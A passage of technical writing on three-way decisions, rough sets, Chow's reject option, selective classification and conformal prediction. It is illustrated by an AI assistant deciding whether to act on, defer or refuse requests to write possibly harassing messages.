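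Jia and Liu propose a way to combine several people's estimates of a loss. Suppose five experts rate the same loss at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2. The method turns each rating into an interval. The lower end is the average of all ratings no higher than it, and the upper end is the average of all ratings no lower than it, so a rating of 3 becomes the interval from 2.5 to 3.33. Averaging the five intervals gives a group loss between 2.36 and 3.25. Jia and Liu then calculate thresholds from these intervals in several ways, including an optimistic and a pessimistic one, so somebody still has to choose an attitude to risk.

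The application is an influenza alert. A health department that ignores a real outbreak lets it spread, while a false alarm can cause panic. The experts are all estimating the same city's losses, so it makes sense to treat their differences as errors that partly cancel out. The user and Keller, however, are not estimating the same quantity.

Even a plain average of their losses depends on the units each person uses. Averaging the three tables above gives thresholds of about 0.91 and 0.43, so the assistant acts on 10 requests, defers 20 and refuses 10. Suppose Keller multiplies all his figures by ten. His own thresholds stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between his losses, but the averaged thresholds become 0.97 and 0.56. The assistant now acts on 10 requests, defers 10 and refuses 20, as Keller wanted. To prevent this, whoever merges the tables must first decide how much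 one unit of Keller's loss is worth in units of the user's, which is the moral question the merger was supposed to settle.

In practice, the company that runs the assistant will choose the figures. It hears users' complaints and sees the moderators' wages, but people in Keller's position may never learn that an assistant helped to write the message. This gives some reason to expect the company to set λPN too low, unless publicity or the law makes it bear part of that loss. Publishing the figures would at least let outsiders see how much weight the company gives to people who are not its customers.

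### Thresholds without losses

Some researchers try to avoid the estimation problem by calculating thresholds from the data. In *Analysis of Data-Driven Parameters in Game-Theoretic Rough Sets*, Herbert and Yao (2011) present a model that learns the thresholds through a game instead of taking them from users or from costs. The players are properties of the classification, such as its accuracy and the share of cases it decides. A stricter α may raise accuracy but lower the share of cases decided, and the game is used to find a compromise. In *Formulating Game Strategies in Game-Theoretic Rough Sets*, Azam and Yao (2013) explain that the strategies generally start from an initial pair of thresholds, so the designer has to choose the properties, their payoffs and usually a starting point. None of the players represents Keller, and a classification can be accurate overall while most of its errors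 fall on people like him.

The information-theoretic version sets the thresholds to leave the least uncertainty within the three regions. Deng and Yao treat it as another special case of a general optimisation problem. Uncertainty is measured by *entropy*, which is zero when all the cases in a region have the same verdict and highest, at one bit, when they are evenly split. With each region weighted by its size, Pawlak's regions for the 40 requests have an average entropy of 0.74 bits. The lowest possible average is 0.60 bits, which comes from the same regions that the losses produced, with 10 requests to act on, 20 to defer and 10 to refuse.

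The agreement is a coincidence of the chosen figures. Entropy depends only on how mixed the verdicts are, so this method would give the same regions whether a harassing message caused trivial annoyance or drove its target to suicide. It also gives equal weight to refusing a permissible request and carrying out a harassing one. That may be acceptable when a designer knows nothing about the consequences of errors, but a designer who writes a rule against harassment already believes that some are worse than others.

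## What three-way decisions add to Bayesian abstention

The calculation that produces α and β is older than rough sets. Chow's rule for when to leave a character unread uses the same calculation, and the three-way rule is identical to Chow's rule when there are two verdicts and both kinds of error are equally bad.

### Chow's rule with two verdicts

Chow's cost model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes, assigns one cost to a wrong answer and another to withholding an answer. The best strategy is to withhold whenever the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of withholding. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the most likely answer has probability m, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the classifier abstains when

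1 − m > d, which is the same as m < 1 − d.

For the assistant, m is the larger of p, the probability that the request is permissible, and 1 − p. The assistant therefore acts if p ≥ 1 − d, refuses if p ≤ d, and defers in between. Deferring is worthwhile only if its loss, d, is below 1/2, because the more likely of the two verdicts is wrong at most half the time.

The decision-theoretic rough set is Bayesian abstention with probabilities estimated by counting verdicts in a table. When both errors have a loss of 1, the simplified rough set formulas α = 1 − d/λPN and β = d/λNP become α = 1 − d and β = d, which are Chow's thresholds. Unequal losses, such as 10 for helping a harasser and 4 for turning away an honest creditor, move the thresholds, but the system still picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Granules don't change the method either, because the shares in a granule estimate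 the probability of each answer given the observed features, and Chow's rule uses that same probability.

Chow also showed in 1970 that the error rate can be derived from the share of cases left undecided. Suppose the assistant treats both kinds of error alike. If it can never defer, it makes at least nine errors on the 40 requests: three on hostile messages about public figures, five on critical messages about private people, and one on hostile messages about private people. As d falls, it defers the most evenly split granule first.

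| Cost of deferring (d) | Requests deferred | Errors on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 1 |
| Below 0.1 | 30 | 0 |

Each step removes the errors that the newly deferred granule would have produced, which at the first step is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the probabilities are right, a company can therefore work out the error rate from the number of requests its assistant defers at each value of d, without checking any verdicts. *Classification with Reject Option* describes the error-reject curve, which plots these two quantities, as a common way to show how such a system performs. Pawlak's regions are the last point on this curve.

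### How much the superiority result shows

*The superiority of three-way decisions in probabilistic rough set models* (Yao, 2011) compares the probabilistic three-way rule with a probabilistic two-way rule and with Pawlak's original rule. Under certain conditions on the losses assigned to errors, the probabilistic three-way rule is better than both. This is consistent with the results for the 40 requests, where the three-way rule had the lowest mean loss of the three.

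Most of the result follows from a fact about minimums. The smallest of three numbers cannot be larger than the smallest of any two of them, so for every value of p

min{R(act), R(defer), R(refuse)} ≤ min{R(act), R(refuse)}.

Averaging over granules preserves the inequality, and makes it strict if at least one granule has a p strictly between β and α. This is the step that uses the conditions on costs. Pawlak's rule chooses among the same three actions by a different criterion, so it can at best equal a rule that always takes the action with the lowest expected cost. None of this depends on rough sets. If the assistant could also offer a milder letter, the same argument would prove four-way decisions superior to three-way ones.

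The argument assumes that the system knows the probabilities. Suppose it estimates from the record that 80 percent of requests of some kind are permissible, but the true figure is 95 percent. An assistant with only two options writes the message, because 0.8 is above the cut-off of 0.714, and its true expected loss is 0.5. An assistant that can defer asks a question instead and loses 1, which is twice as much. Chow's rule has the same weakness. When the estimates are systematically wrong, separate thresholds for the two verdicts can do better than the single threshold that Chow's equal costs imply.

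### Deciding without probabilities

If the probabilistic version is Bayesian, the obvious candidate for something distinctive is Pawlak's original rule, which needs no probabilities. A Bayesian can reproduce that rule by using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The system acts only if acting is best under every probability in the set, refuses only if refusing is best under every one, and otherwise defers. For a mixed granule, the set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1. For a unanimous granule, it contains only 1 or only 0.

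We can get a less extreme set by adding two imaginary requests to each granule and allowing them to be both permissible, both impermissible or anything in between. With the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.25 from the Keller example, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Permissible requests in the granule | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Decision with the moderate set | Pawlak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
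| 1 of 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Defer | Act |
| 10 of 10 | 0.83 | 1 | Defer | Act |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.998 | 1 | Act | Act |
| 999 of 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | Act | Defer |
| 7 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | Defer | Defer |
| 1 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Refuse | Defer |

Unlike Pawlak's rule, the moderate set responds to the amount of evidence. The reply succeeds, but it means giving up the view, held by many Bayesians, that a rational agent should have one probability for each event. Pawlak's rule is still easier to use because nobody has to agree on losses or on the number of imaginary requests, which might appeal to a company with no data on the harm from harassing messages. But the rule avoids those choices only by treating deferral as if it caused no loss.

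### Conflicting and missing evidence

The version of the theory with two evaluations can distinguish conflicting evidence from absent evidence. Doctors face both situations. *Exploring Medical Data Classification with Three-Way Decision Trees* (Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci) separates cases where a doctor finds the evidence too thin for a reasonable decision from cases where several clinicians assess the same patient and disagree.

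A single probability cannot show this difference. Suppose p is 0.5 both when the user has sent no documents and when the user has sent the tenancy agreement and Keller's plea to be left alone. Chow's rule and the decision-theoretic rough set both treat the two requests identically.

A Bayesian can reply by describing the possible states in more detail and no longer treating deferral as a single action with a fixed loss. The states now include whether the debt is real and whether Keller has asked the user to stop. Asking a question becomes the first step of a plan, and another decision follows it. If the documents are missing and the answer would settle the matter, the plan has an expected loss of 1, all from asking the question. If the documents are already there and conflict, another question leaves p at 0.5. Asking and then refusing has an expected loss of 3, compared with 2 for refusing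 at once. So the assistant should ask the first user a question but not the second. Sending the second request to a moderator is a separate option with its own loss.

This reply also succeeds, and unlike the two evaluations it measures the value of asking a question. But it requires a model of what users are likely to answer, and how truthfully, which a small company may not have. Keeping two counters, one for reasons to help and one for reasons not to, is a reasonable substitute. The objection counts against the most developed rough set model as much as it does against Chow's rule as engineers usually apply it.

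### The list of features behind a verdict

A rough set system can always list the features a decision was based on. If the assistant refuses to write to Keller, the company can report that the target was a private person, the tone was hostile, and reviewers had turned down nine in ten such requests. The user could then point out that the record contains nothing about debts.

But a conditional probability includes the same list. The number 0.1 is the probability of "permissible" given a private target and a hostile tone, so anyone who calculates it has to know the target and tone. A Bayesian table of these two features would therefore be just as easy to contest as Pawlak's. Many modern classifiers are opaque because they condition on the whole text through millions of learned weights, and a rough set built on features from such a network would be no easier to contest.

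The list applies to decision trees as well as rough sets. A tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether the user has sent more than five messages. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026) adds a zone around each cut-off, say from four to six messages. Inside the zone, the tree still classifies the case by blending the results of both branches, but flags the classification as uncertain. In theory, the best zone contains the cases whose chance of error is greater than the penalty for a flag divided by the penalty for an error, which is Chow's rule applied to one test. On a mammography dataset, one version flagged 10.8 percent of the cases and gained 0.71 percent in accuracy on the others.

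Smits criticises three-way decisions for applying the same thresholds to every split, however clear it is. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because Smits's cost ratio does not vary with the split either. The zone is wider around some cut-offs because errors extend further from them, and a rough set with fine enough granules would also defer more cases there.

The Bayesian replies therefore succeed on all three points, at least for choosing an action. Rough sets are still useful in practice because they require the designer to write down the features and past verdicts first. That is good discipline for a harassment rule, but it gives no reason to defer that a Bayesian wouldn't already have.

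### Selective classification

Other methods of abstention differ more in what they guarantee than in when they abstain. Chow's rule guarantees the lowest expected loss, but only if the probabilities are correct. *Selective classification* is meant to give a guarantee that a designer can check. It pairs a classifier with a second component that selects which cases to answer. The designer tests the system on labelled cases and sets the second component so that, with high confidence, the error rate among answered cases stays below a limit.

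The error limit that a test can support depends heavily on the number of cases. For a rule fixed in advance, 90 answered cases in a row without an error support a limit of 5 percent at 99 percent confidence. Ten in a row, as with the public and critical requests, support a limit of only about 37 percent. An assistant can also meet almost any limit by answering very few requests, so the error rate means little without the share of requests answered.

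In *Three-way Learnability*, Campagner and Ciucci connect this method to three-way decisions. Following Chow, they set the loss at 1 for an error and less than 0.5 for an abstention, then calculate how many labelled examples are enough to learn a good rule. Their results assume that at least one available rule makes no errors, possibly because it abstains a lot. Under that assumption, halving the tolerated error rate roughly doubles the number of examples needed to control errors, and halving the tolerated excess of abstentions roughly quadruples the number needed to control abstentions.

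One form of selective prediction is a special case of three-way decisions. The system keeps every candidate rule that agrees with all past verdicts and answers only when those rules all give the same answer. If one of the candidates is right about every case, the system never makes an error, and the guaranteed upper limit on how often it abstains shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of past verdicts.

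That condition is hard to meet for harassment. Three of the four granules are mixed, so no rule based on target and tone could match every label. If reviewers disagreed about identical messages, no rule could do so, however many features the system had. Campagner and Ciucci leave open whether the connection holds when no candidate rule is perfect.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* guarantees an error rate without requiring correct probabilities. For each possible verdict, the assistant measures how strange the new case would look with that verdict, compared with past cases. It drops the verdicts that would make the case too strange and returns the rest as a set. If one verdict is left, the assistant can act or refuse, and if both are left, it defers.

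Suppose an earlier record had the same four shares as the table of 40 requests, so those 40 can serve as a fresh comparison group. A verdict's strangeness is one minus its share in the granule. For each possible verdict on a new request, the method calculates the fraction of requests, including the new one, whose verdicts are at least as strange. If a new hostile message about a private person were permissible, its verdict would have a strangeness of 0.9. Only one of the 40 past requests has a verdict that strange, so the fraction is (1 + 1)/41, or about 0.05. If the message were not permissible, the strangeness would be 0.1 and the fraction 31/41, or about 0.76. An assistant with a tolerated error rate of 10 percent drops every verdict whose fraction is 0.10 or less, so it drops "permissible" and refuses.

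| Tolerated error rate | Act | Defer | Refuse | Errors on the 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The first row matches Pawlak's regions, and the second matches the regions derived from the Keller losses. The correct verdict is guaranteed to fall outside the set no more often than the tolerated rate, provided that old and new requests come independently from the same source. "Correct" here means the verdict the reviewers would give. Whether a borderline message has a correct verdict is a separate question.

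A deferral counts as correct because a set containing both verdicts cannot be wrong. The four errors in the last row are 10 percent of all requests but 13 percent of the 30 that the assistant decided. Three of the four errors are hostile messages about public figures. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) calls it a misconception that the method can guarantee only an overall average. A company could, for instance, calibrate separately for private targets, though it would have half as many past requests to use.

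The condition about the source is harder to avoid. Once users learn that a polite tone gets a letter written, they will rephrase their requests, and the old requests will no longer be a fair comparison. According to the same article, some versions of the method tolerate such shifts, but the designer has to specify them in advance.

Conformal prediction also ignores losses, which three-way decisions take into account. In *Three-way decision and conformal prediction*, Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) try to combine the benefits of both. They use the loss of a three-way classifier as the strangeness score, which produces a conformal predictor with a guaranteed error rate. They then convert that predictor back into a three-way classifier and examine when the result matches the original.

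If the two verdicts are act and refuse, an error can be given a loss of 1 and deferring a loss of d. In one construction, a verdict is then unchanged after the round trip if the original classifier was wrong on at most a share d of past cases. With d = 0.1, the assistant could have made up to four errors on 40 requests. This explains how a three-way classifier can have a valid error guarantee even when its probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. But the test counts only total errors, so a classifier could pass even if most of its errors were on messages about private people.

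Campagner and colleagues tried the conversion on 12 datasets with two kinds of classifier and found no significant difference in accuracy between the three-way classifiers and their converted versions. Both were more accurate than ordinary classifiers that had to give one answer. They acknowledge that this was to be expected, because the accuracy measure gave credit for cautious answers and the three-way classifiers were built to maximise that measure.

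The same work covers more than two verdicts. The general rule, reprinted with the article in Campagner's *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference* (2022), picks the set of verdicts with the lowest expected loss and assigns a higher loss to larger sets. Suppose the probabilities are 45 percent for writing the letter as asked, 45 percent for a milder letter and 10 percent for refusing. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0.2 for a pair that includes the right verdict and 0.4 for keeping all three open, the best answer is "one of the two letters", with an expected loss of 0.28. A moderator who received that answer would know that refusal was unlikely to be right, which a bare deferral would not show, but the system still reaches the answer by minimising expected loss.

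### A trained "undecided" class

A designer can also train a model on examples that people have labelled as undecided. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means the evidence supports neither acting nor blocking. Most of the data came from collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the pairs that did neither were labelled TBD. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all the new projects.

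The model was right on 83 percent of 44,597 test cases. It classified 80 percent of the TBD cases correctly but answered NO to 8 percent of them and YES to 12 percent, which in deployment would be unsupported actions. On the validation data, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Chandrasekaran cautions that this result is not a universal guarantee and needs to be checked again in any new domain.

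Chandrasekaran argues that a learned TBD class lets the model learn from ambiguous examples, whereas a threshold only filters its output afterwards. The evidence that a learned class works better is weak. Forcing the model to choose between YES and NO lowered its average score across the three classes from 0.83 to 0.49, but a model that can't answer TBD necessarily scores zero on that class. The comparison also applied thresholds to the model that had already learned TBD. A fairer test would train a separate YES/NO model and let it defer as often as the three-class model.

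In Bayesian terms, the new class adds a third state of the world, "reviewers would call this undecided". The model estimates the probability of that state, but the assistant's choice of action still depends on the losses. When the model learns to defer depends on what the labels mean. TBD in these data marks a sentence that leaves something out, so a model trained on them might learn to defer when nobody has said whether Keller replied. It would have no basis for deferring on a message that is complete, true and cruel, unless people had labelled such messages as undecided too.

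### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

All these methods handle ambiguity better than novelty, the other reason that Hendrickx and colleagues give for abstaining. Chow assumed that the designer knows every class and how its members are distributed. Under that assumption, no case is novel, and overlap between classes is the only reason to abstain. A real classifier is trained on a limited sample and often gives high-confidence answers for cases far outside it.

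Suppose the user asks for a message that reads "How nice that your daughter has started at the school on Linden Street". The message is friendly and contains no insult, but Keller could read it as a threat. If the training data contained no veiled threats, a classifier might give the message a 97 percent chance of being permissible, and the assistant would act under every threshold used so far. A table of features that recorded the tone as friendly would be no safer, because a case lacks precedents in the table only when the table records what is unfamiliar about it.

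Conformal prediction can detect some unfamiliar cases by returning an empty set of verdicts, but whether it does depends on the strangeness score. If the score is the distance to the nearest past case with the same verdict, a request unlike any other is strange under both verdicts, and the set is empty. Campagner and colleagues illustrate the method with a different score, the distance to the nearest case with the same verdict divided by the distance to the nearest case with the other. For a request far from all past cases, the two distances are nearly equal, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a request halfway between two well-known groups. Familiar cases can also produce an empty set. At a tolerated error rate of 40 percent, the method drops both verdicts for critical messages about private people, an evenly split granule with ten cases on record.

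A Bayesian can model novelty by giving some probability to kinds of request that the data do not contain, or by letting uncertainty grow as requests become less like past cases. Whether this works depends on how well the designer anticipated the ways new requests might differ.

The two kinds of case also need different remedies. More labelled examples of veiled threats would help the classifier recognise the next one, but a mixed granule stays mixed until the assistant can observe another feature.

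## How the boundary changes with the features a system observes

A third feature for the 40 requests could be whether the message belongs to a formal complaint, such as a letter to a housing tribunal about a flatmate's unpaid rent. Suppose the reviewers go back through the record and add this feature without changing any verdict. None of the requests that were both public and critical belonged to a complaint, so that granule stays whole, while the other three granules each split in two.

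| Target and tone | Formal complaint | Requests | Permissible | Region under Pawlak's rule | Action with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, critical | No | 10 | 10 | Positive | Act |
| Public, hostile | Yes | 4 | 3 | Boundary | Defer |
| Public, hostile | No | 6 | 4 | Boundary | Defer |
| Private, critical | Yes | 5 | 5 | Positive | Act |
| Private, critical | No | 5 | 0 | Negative | Refuse |
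| Private, hostile | Yes | 2 | 1 | Boundary | Defer |
| Private, hostile | No | 8 | 0 | Negative | Refuse |

Pawlak's boundary falls from 30 requests to 12. The assistant now acts on 15 requests and refuses 13, whereas with two features it never refused. The new feature separates critical messages about private people perfectly but barely helps with hostile messages about public figures. Some of those may remain undecided no matter which features are added.

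### Why Pawlak's boundary can only shrink

If all ten requests in a granule are permissible, so are all the requests in any part of it, however the reviewers divide it. The same holds if all ten are impermissible. Dividing a mixed granule may produce parts with only one kind of request, parts that are still mixed, or both.

In symbols, let B be a set of features and C a larger set that contains B. Any case that matches x on every feature in C also matches x on every feature in B, so

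C(x) ⊆ B(x).

If B(x) lies wholly inside X, then so does C(x). If B(x) contains no member of X, neither does C(x). With a subscript for the features in use, it follows that

POS_B(X) ⊆ POS_C(X)

NEG_B(X) ⊆ NEG_C(X)

BND_C(X) ⊆ BND_B(X).

Yao and Zhao (2008), in *Attribute reduction in decision-theoretic rough set models*, conclude that a verdict that is certain given a few features stays the same when more are added. An assistant that follows Pawlak's rule therefore never has to reverse a decision about a recorded case because it has learned one more fact. But the proof assumes that the record doesn't change. A unanimous granule can still become mixed if new requests arrive or if reviewers change their minds after seeing the new feature.

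### Reducts

Features take effort to collect, so rough set researchers look for small sets that can replace the full set. A *reduct* is a set of features that keeps the positive region of the full set and would lose part of it if any one feature were dropped. "Positive region" here has a wider meaning and covers every case that can be classified with certainty from the features, whether as permissible or as impermissible.

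With all three features, the table settles 28 requests. It settles 10 without the complaint feature, 13 without tone and 5 without target. Removing any feature reduces the number of requests settled, so the three together are the table's only reduct.

Now suppose a fourth column records whether the message quotes a case number, and that all the complaints do and no other message does. Either of the last two columns can then be removed, but not both, so the table has two reducts. Zhang and Miao (2017), in *Three-way attribute reducts*, call the features that appear in every reduct the *core*, which here consists of target and tone. The two reducts are equally good by definition, but a user can invent a case number in seconds, while a tribunal can confirm whether it has received a complaint. The table doesn't record this difference, so the designer has to know it.

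Zhang and Miao also warn that exact reducts can overfit noisy data. One mistaken verdict can make a feature indispensable only because that feature separates the mistaken case from the others. They propose accepting sets of features that keep most of the positive region.

### When a new feature adds to the boundary

The boundary derived from the losses also shrinks, from 20 requests to 12, but some requests move into it. All ten critical messages about private people leave, and two hostile messages about private people enter from the refusal region. With two features, the assistant refused all ten requests in the hostile granule because only one was permissible. Adding the complaint column separates out two complaints, one of which was permissible. Their probability of being permissible is therefore 0.5, which lies between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9, so the assistant defers both.

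If the new column had split only this granule, the boundary would have grown from 20 to 22. Yao and Zhao show that the probabilistic positive region can lose cases in the same way. This makes reducts harder to find, because dropping one feature may change the regions and then dropping a second may restore them. A designer therefore has to test every smaller set of features, not just those with one feature fewer.

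Zhang and Miao (2016), in *Quantitative/qualitative region-change uncertainty/certainty in attribute reduction*, trace the behaviour to a fact about averages. The share of permissible requests in a granule always lies between the lowest and highest shares of its parts. For the private and hostile granule,

0.1 = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.

When a granule splits, its parts can have higher or lower shares than the original, so they can cross either threshold. At least one part of a refused granule is still refused, and at least one part of an accepted granule is still accepted, but the other parts can end up in any region.

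Regions can even exchange cases without changing size. In a 12-case example from the same article, an extra feature moves three cases from the positive region to the boundary and three others from the boundary to the positive region. Each region still contains six cases, so a company that tracked only the number of deferrals would conclude that the feature had made no difference, although half of the cases had changed region.

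### Why the expected loss cannot rise

The mean loss on the 40 requests falls from 0.60 to 0.30, because the 12 deferrals each add a loss of 1 and every other decision is correct. The two requests that entered the boundary contribute to the improvement, since deferring both gives a loss of 2, while refusing both would turn away one honest user, for a loss of 4. The new feature revealed that the assistant had been too confident about these two requests.

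The same reasoning applies to any feature that costs nothing to observe. Let V(p) be the lowest expected loss available when the probability of "permissible" is p:

V(p) = min{10(1 − p), 1, 4p}.

Each of the three expressions is a straight line in p, and the minimum of straight lines is *concave*. This means that its value at an average of two probabilities is at least the average of its values at those probabilities. Suppose a granule with share p splits into parts with shares p₁ and p₂, which contain fractions w and 1 − w of its requests. Then

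V(p) ≥ w·V(p₁) + (1 − w)·V(p₂).

The proof starts with the best action for the undivided granule. Its expected loss is linear in p, so its expected loss on the whole granule is the weighted average of its expected losses in the two parts. In each part, the best action for that part does at least as well. The assistant could always ignore the new feature and do what it did before, so being able to respond to the feature cannot raise the expected loss. For private and hostile requests, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

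The saving is 1 per request for private and critical messages, 0.2 for private and hostile ones, and zero for both public granules. For hostile messages about public figures, the new column changes the probability from 0.7 to either 0.75 or 0.67, but the assistant still defers them all. A feature reduces the expected loss only where it can change the action. The average saving over the 40 requests is 0.30, so checking every request for a complaint is worthwhile only if each check adds less than 0.30 to the loss.

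In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The guarantee depends on how the system uses the evidence. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) considers decision-makers who fail to choose the best action at some probabilities. More informative data can hurt them if and only if their expected loss is not a concave function of the probability. It cannot hurt a system that uses Pawlak's rule, because that rule's expected loss is concave. With the Keller losses, the expected loss is 1 at every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 at either end.

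Thresholds chosen by hand can fail the test. Suppose the losses stay the same, but the company tells the assistant to refuse only when at most 5 percent of similar requests were permissible. The assistant refuses a granule of 20 requests, one of which is permissible, at a mean loss of 0.2. A new feature then splits the granule into ten requests with one permissible and ten with none. The assistant now defers the first ten, and the mean loss rises to 0.5. With the β of 0.25 that follows from the losses, it would have refused both halves, and the mean loss would have stayed at 0.2.

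### Small granules and empty boundaries

In the concavity argument, the shares are true probabilities, but here they are estimated from 40 requests. Each yes-or-no feature can double the number of granules, so 20 features allow more than a million, far more than 40 requests can fill. Even with three features, one granule contains only two requests. Adding one imaginary request of each kind to every granule lowers the share for private and critical complaints from 5 in 5 to 6 in 7, or about 0.86, so the assistant would defer them instead of acting.

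Suppose the designer instead uses the range of probabilities obtained by adding two imaginary requests to each granule. If all 20 requests in a granule are permissible, the lowest probability is 20/22, or about 0.91, so the assistant acts. If a free feature unrelated to harassment then splits the granule into two tens, the lowest probability in each is 10/12, or about 0.83, so the assistant needlessly defers all 20 requests. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows more generally that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible decision theories for such agents. A designer who uses ranges to guard against small samples therefore loses the assurance that free evidence is worth having.

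Plain shares have the opposite fault. If the record includes the exact time of each request, every request may be alone in its granule. The boundary is then empty and the loss on the record is zero, whatever the verdicts were. Because of concavity, the loss on the record never rises when the reviewers add a column, even if they fill it with coin tosses.

The fall from 0.60 to 0.30 is therefore weak evidence that complaints matter. Suppose the company tried 100 columns unrelated to the verdicts, each of which split the ten private and critical requests at random into two groups of five. There is about a 55 percent chance that at least one column would perfectly separate the permissible requests from the impermissible ones. The company has to test the complaint column on new requests to find out whether it works.

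Very detailed descriptions also fail to cover new requests. Pawlak and Skowron note that a description using all the feature values of a sampled case may apply to very few others. They recommend searching for more general descriptions, which usually means dropping some features. A request that arrives at 14:07 on a Tuesday may match no earlier request on time, but it can still match some on target and tone.

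### Missing values

A request can also arrive with some of its features unknown. Luo, Hu and Qin (2025), in *Three-Way Decision with Incomplete Information Based on Similarity and Satisfiability*, distinguish four situations. The missing value may be irrelevant to the decision, one of a few known possibilities, or one of the values found in other cases that share a particular feature. In the fourth situation, the feature does not apply. For example, if a user has never written to Keller before, there is no earlier reply from Keller to observe.

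The method treats "not applicable" as a separate value and replaces every other missing value with the set of possible values. The similarity of two cases on a feature is the probability that their actual values match, assuming all possible values are equally likely. For example, if a request may or may not be part of a complaint, its similarity on that feature to a request known to be part of one is 0.5.

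Luo and colleagues combine similarities across several features by taking either the lowest or the product, and this choice can change which requests count as similar. Suppose a request concerns a private person, but its tone and complaint status are both unknown. Its similarity to any fully recorded request about a private person is 0.5 if the lowest value is used and 0.25 if the product is used. With a cut-off of 0.3, it therefore counts as similar to all of those requests using the lowest value, but to none of them using the product.

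In the paper's worked example, switching from the lowest similarity to the product of the similarities turns three of five undecided descriptions into one acceptance and two rejections, without filling in any missing values. The other two stay undecided because they support both acceptance and rejection, and the method does not commit in such conflicts.

The assumption of equal likelihood is doubtful for harassment. A user may leave out whether Keller has asked them to stop because the answer is yes. The reviewers could instead record "did not say" as a separate value and count how often such requests turned out to be permissible.

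### Faked and forbidden features

Good's theorem assumes that observing a feature does not change the cases. But once users learn that the assistant acts on requests made for complaints, they can falsely claim to be making one. Suppose all five users with impermissible private and critical requests add the words "this is for a formal complaint". If the assistant still relies on the old record, it acts on all ten requests in that group, and the mean loss over the 40 requests rises to 1.55, compared with 0.60 without the complaint column and 1.30 under the best two-way rule. Two false claims would be enough to cancel the column's benefit. Pawlak's rule does not prevent this, because the granule the users have joined was unanimous in the old record.

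When the reviewers eventually record the false complaints, the share falls to one half and the assistant goes back to deferring. Honest complainants then have to wait because other users lied. A feature the company can verify, such as the messages already sent from the user's account, is therefore more useful than an equally informative one that the user reports.

The law, a promise of confidentiality or the company's own policy may forbid the assistant to use some informative features. For example, a user's medical history might separate some of the requests in the boundary. Without it, the assistant would then defer more requests, which the company may have good reason to accept.

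Deleting a column does not always remove the information in it. Suppose a company deletes the ethnicity column from its records, but postcode and first language together determine ethnicity. Two cases that match on the remaining features then also match on ethnicity, so the granules are the same as before. The company can check this by forming the granules with and without the ethnicity column. If no granules merge without it, the deletion has not changed any decision on the recorded cases.

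### Features that nobody recorded

Suppose that none of the targets in the five private and critical complaints had asked the user to stop writing, but in a sixth, Keller has. The record has no column for such requests, so the new case falls in a granule with five approvals out of five. The assistant acts, and neither the region nor the probability shows that this case is different.

An unrecorded feature can produce a mixed granule if past cases differed in that feature and the reviewers took it into account. Before the complaint feature had a column, its granule was mixed because the reviewers approved complaints about private people and rejected similar messages that were not complaints. But if the reviewers saw only the text of each letter, they may have approved letters from people whose targets had begged them to stop. The granule would then be unanimous and wrong, and more verdicts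 reached in the same way would increase the assistant's confidence without correcting the error.

The boundary therefore reflects disagreement among recorded verdicts on requests with the same recorded features, and can miss much of what the assistant does not know. Checking only the deferred requests would not reveal these errors. The company would also have to investigate the full history, including the target's side, of a random sample of requests that the assistant decided with confidence. A reviewer may also know things about a deferred case that the assistant cannot observe, which affects when the case is worth handing over.

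### What counts as a feature in a language model

A language model's input is a text, called the *context*, rather than a table with a column for each feature, such as tone. The context contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the user's latest request, or *prompt*. The model converts the context into long lists of numbers, called its *learned representation*. It recalculates these numbers in many successive layers and computes its answer from the result. Training determines which features of the text the numbers encode, and designers do not choose those features one by one.

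The context limits what the model can distinguish, just as a table's columns limit which rows can be told apart. Random sampling may still produce different answers for two users with identical contexts, but those differences won't depend on the users' histories with Keller.

The representation determines how much of the context affects the decision. If a user writes "I need to contact Keller again", the word "again" is in the context, but it may hardly change the numbers that the decision depends on. Adding earlier messages to the context makes a feature available but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. A language model might decide worse with a longer context, for example if fourteen polite messages make it give too little weight to the one in which Keller asked the user to stop. The concavity argument does not rule this out, because it assumes a system that has the correct probability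 and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

Exact matching is of little use for comparing such texts. Two requests that differ by a comma are different inputs, so almost every granule would contain a single case. The boundary would then be nearly empty only because so few cases share a granule, as happens when the record includes exact times. Designers can instead treat two requests as neighbours if their representations are similar enough. Pawlak and Skowron describe the corresponding generalisation of rough sets, in which a case is in the lower approximation if all its neighbours fall under the concept, and in the upper approximation if at least one does.

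Unlike granules, neighbourhoods overlap. Changing one word at a time can turn a polite reminder into a death threat, with each message closely resembling the one before. If groups cannot overlap, keeping every pair of neighbours together puts the reminder and the threat in the same group.

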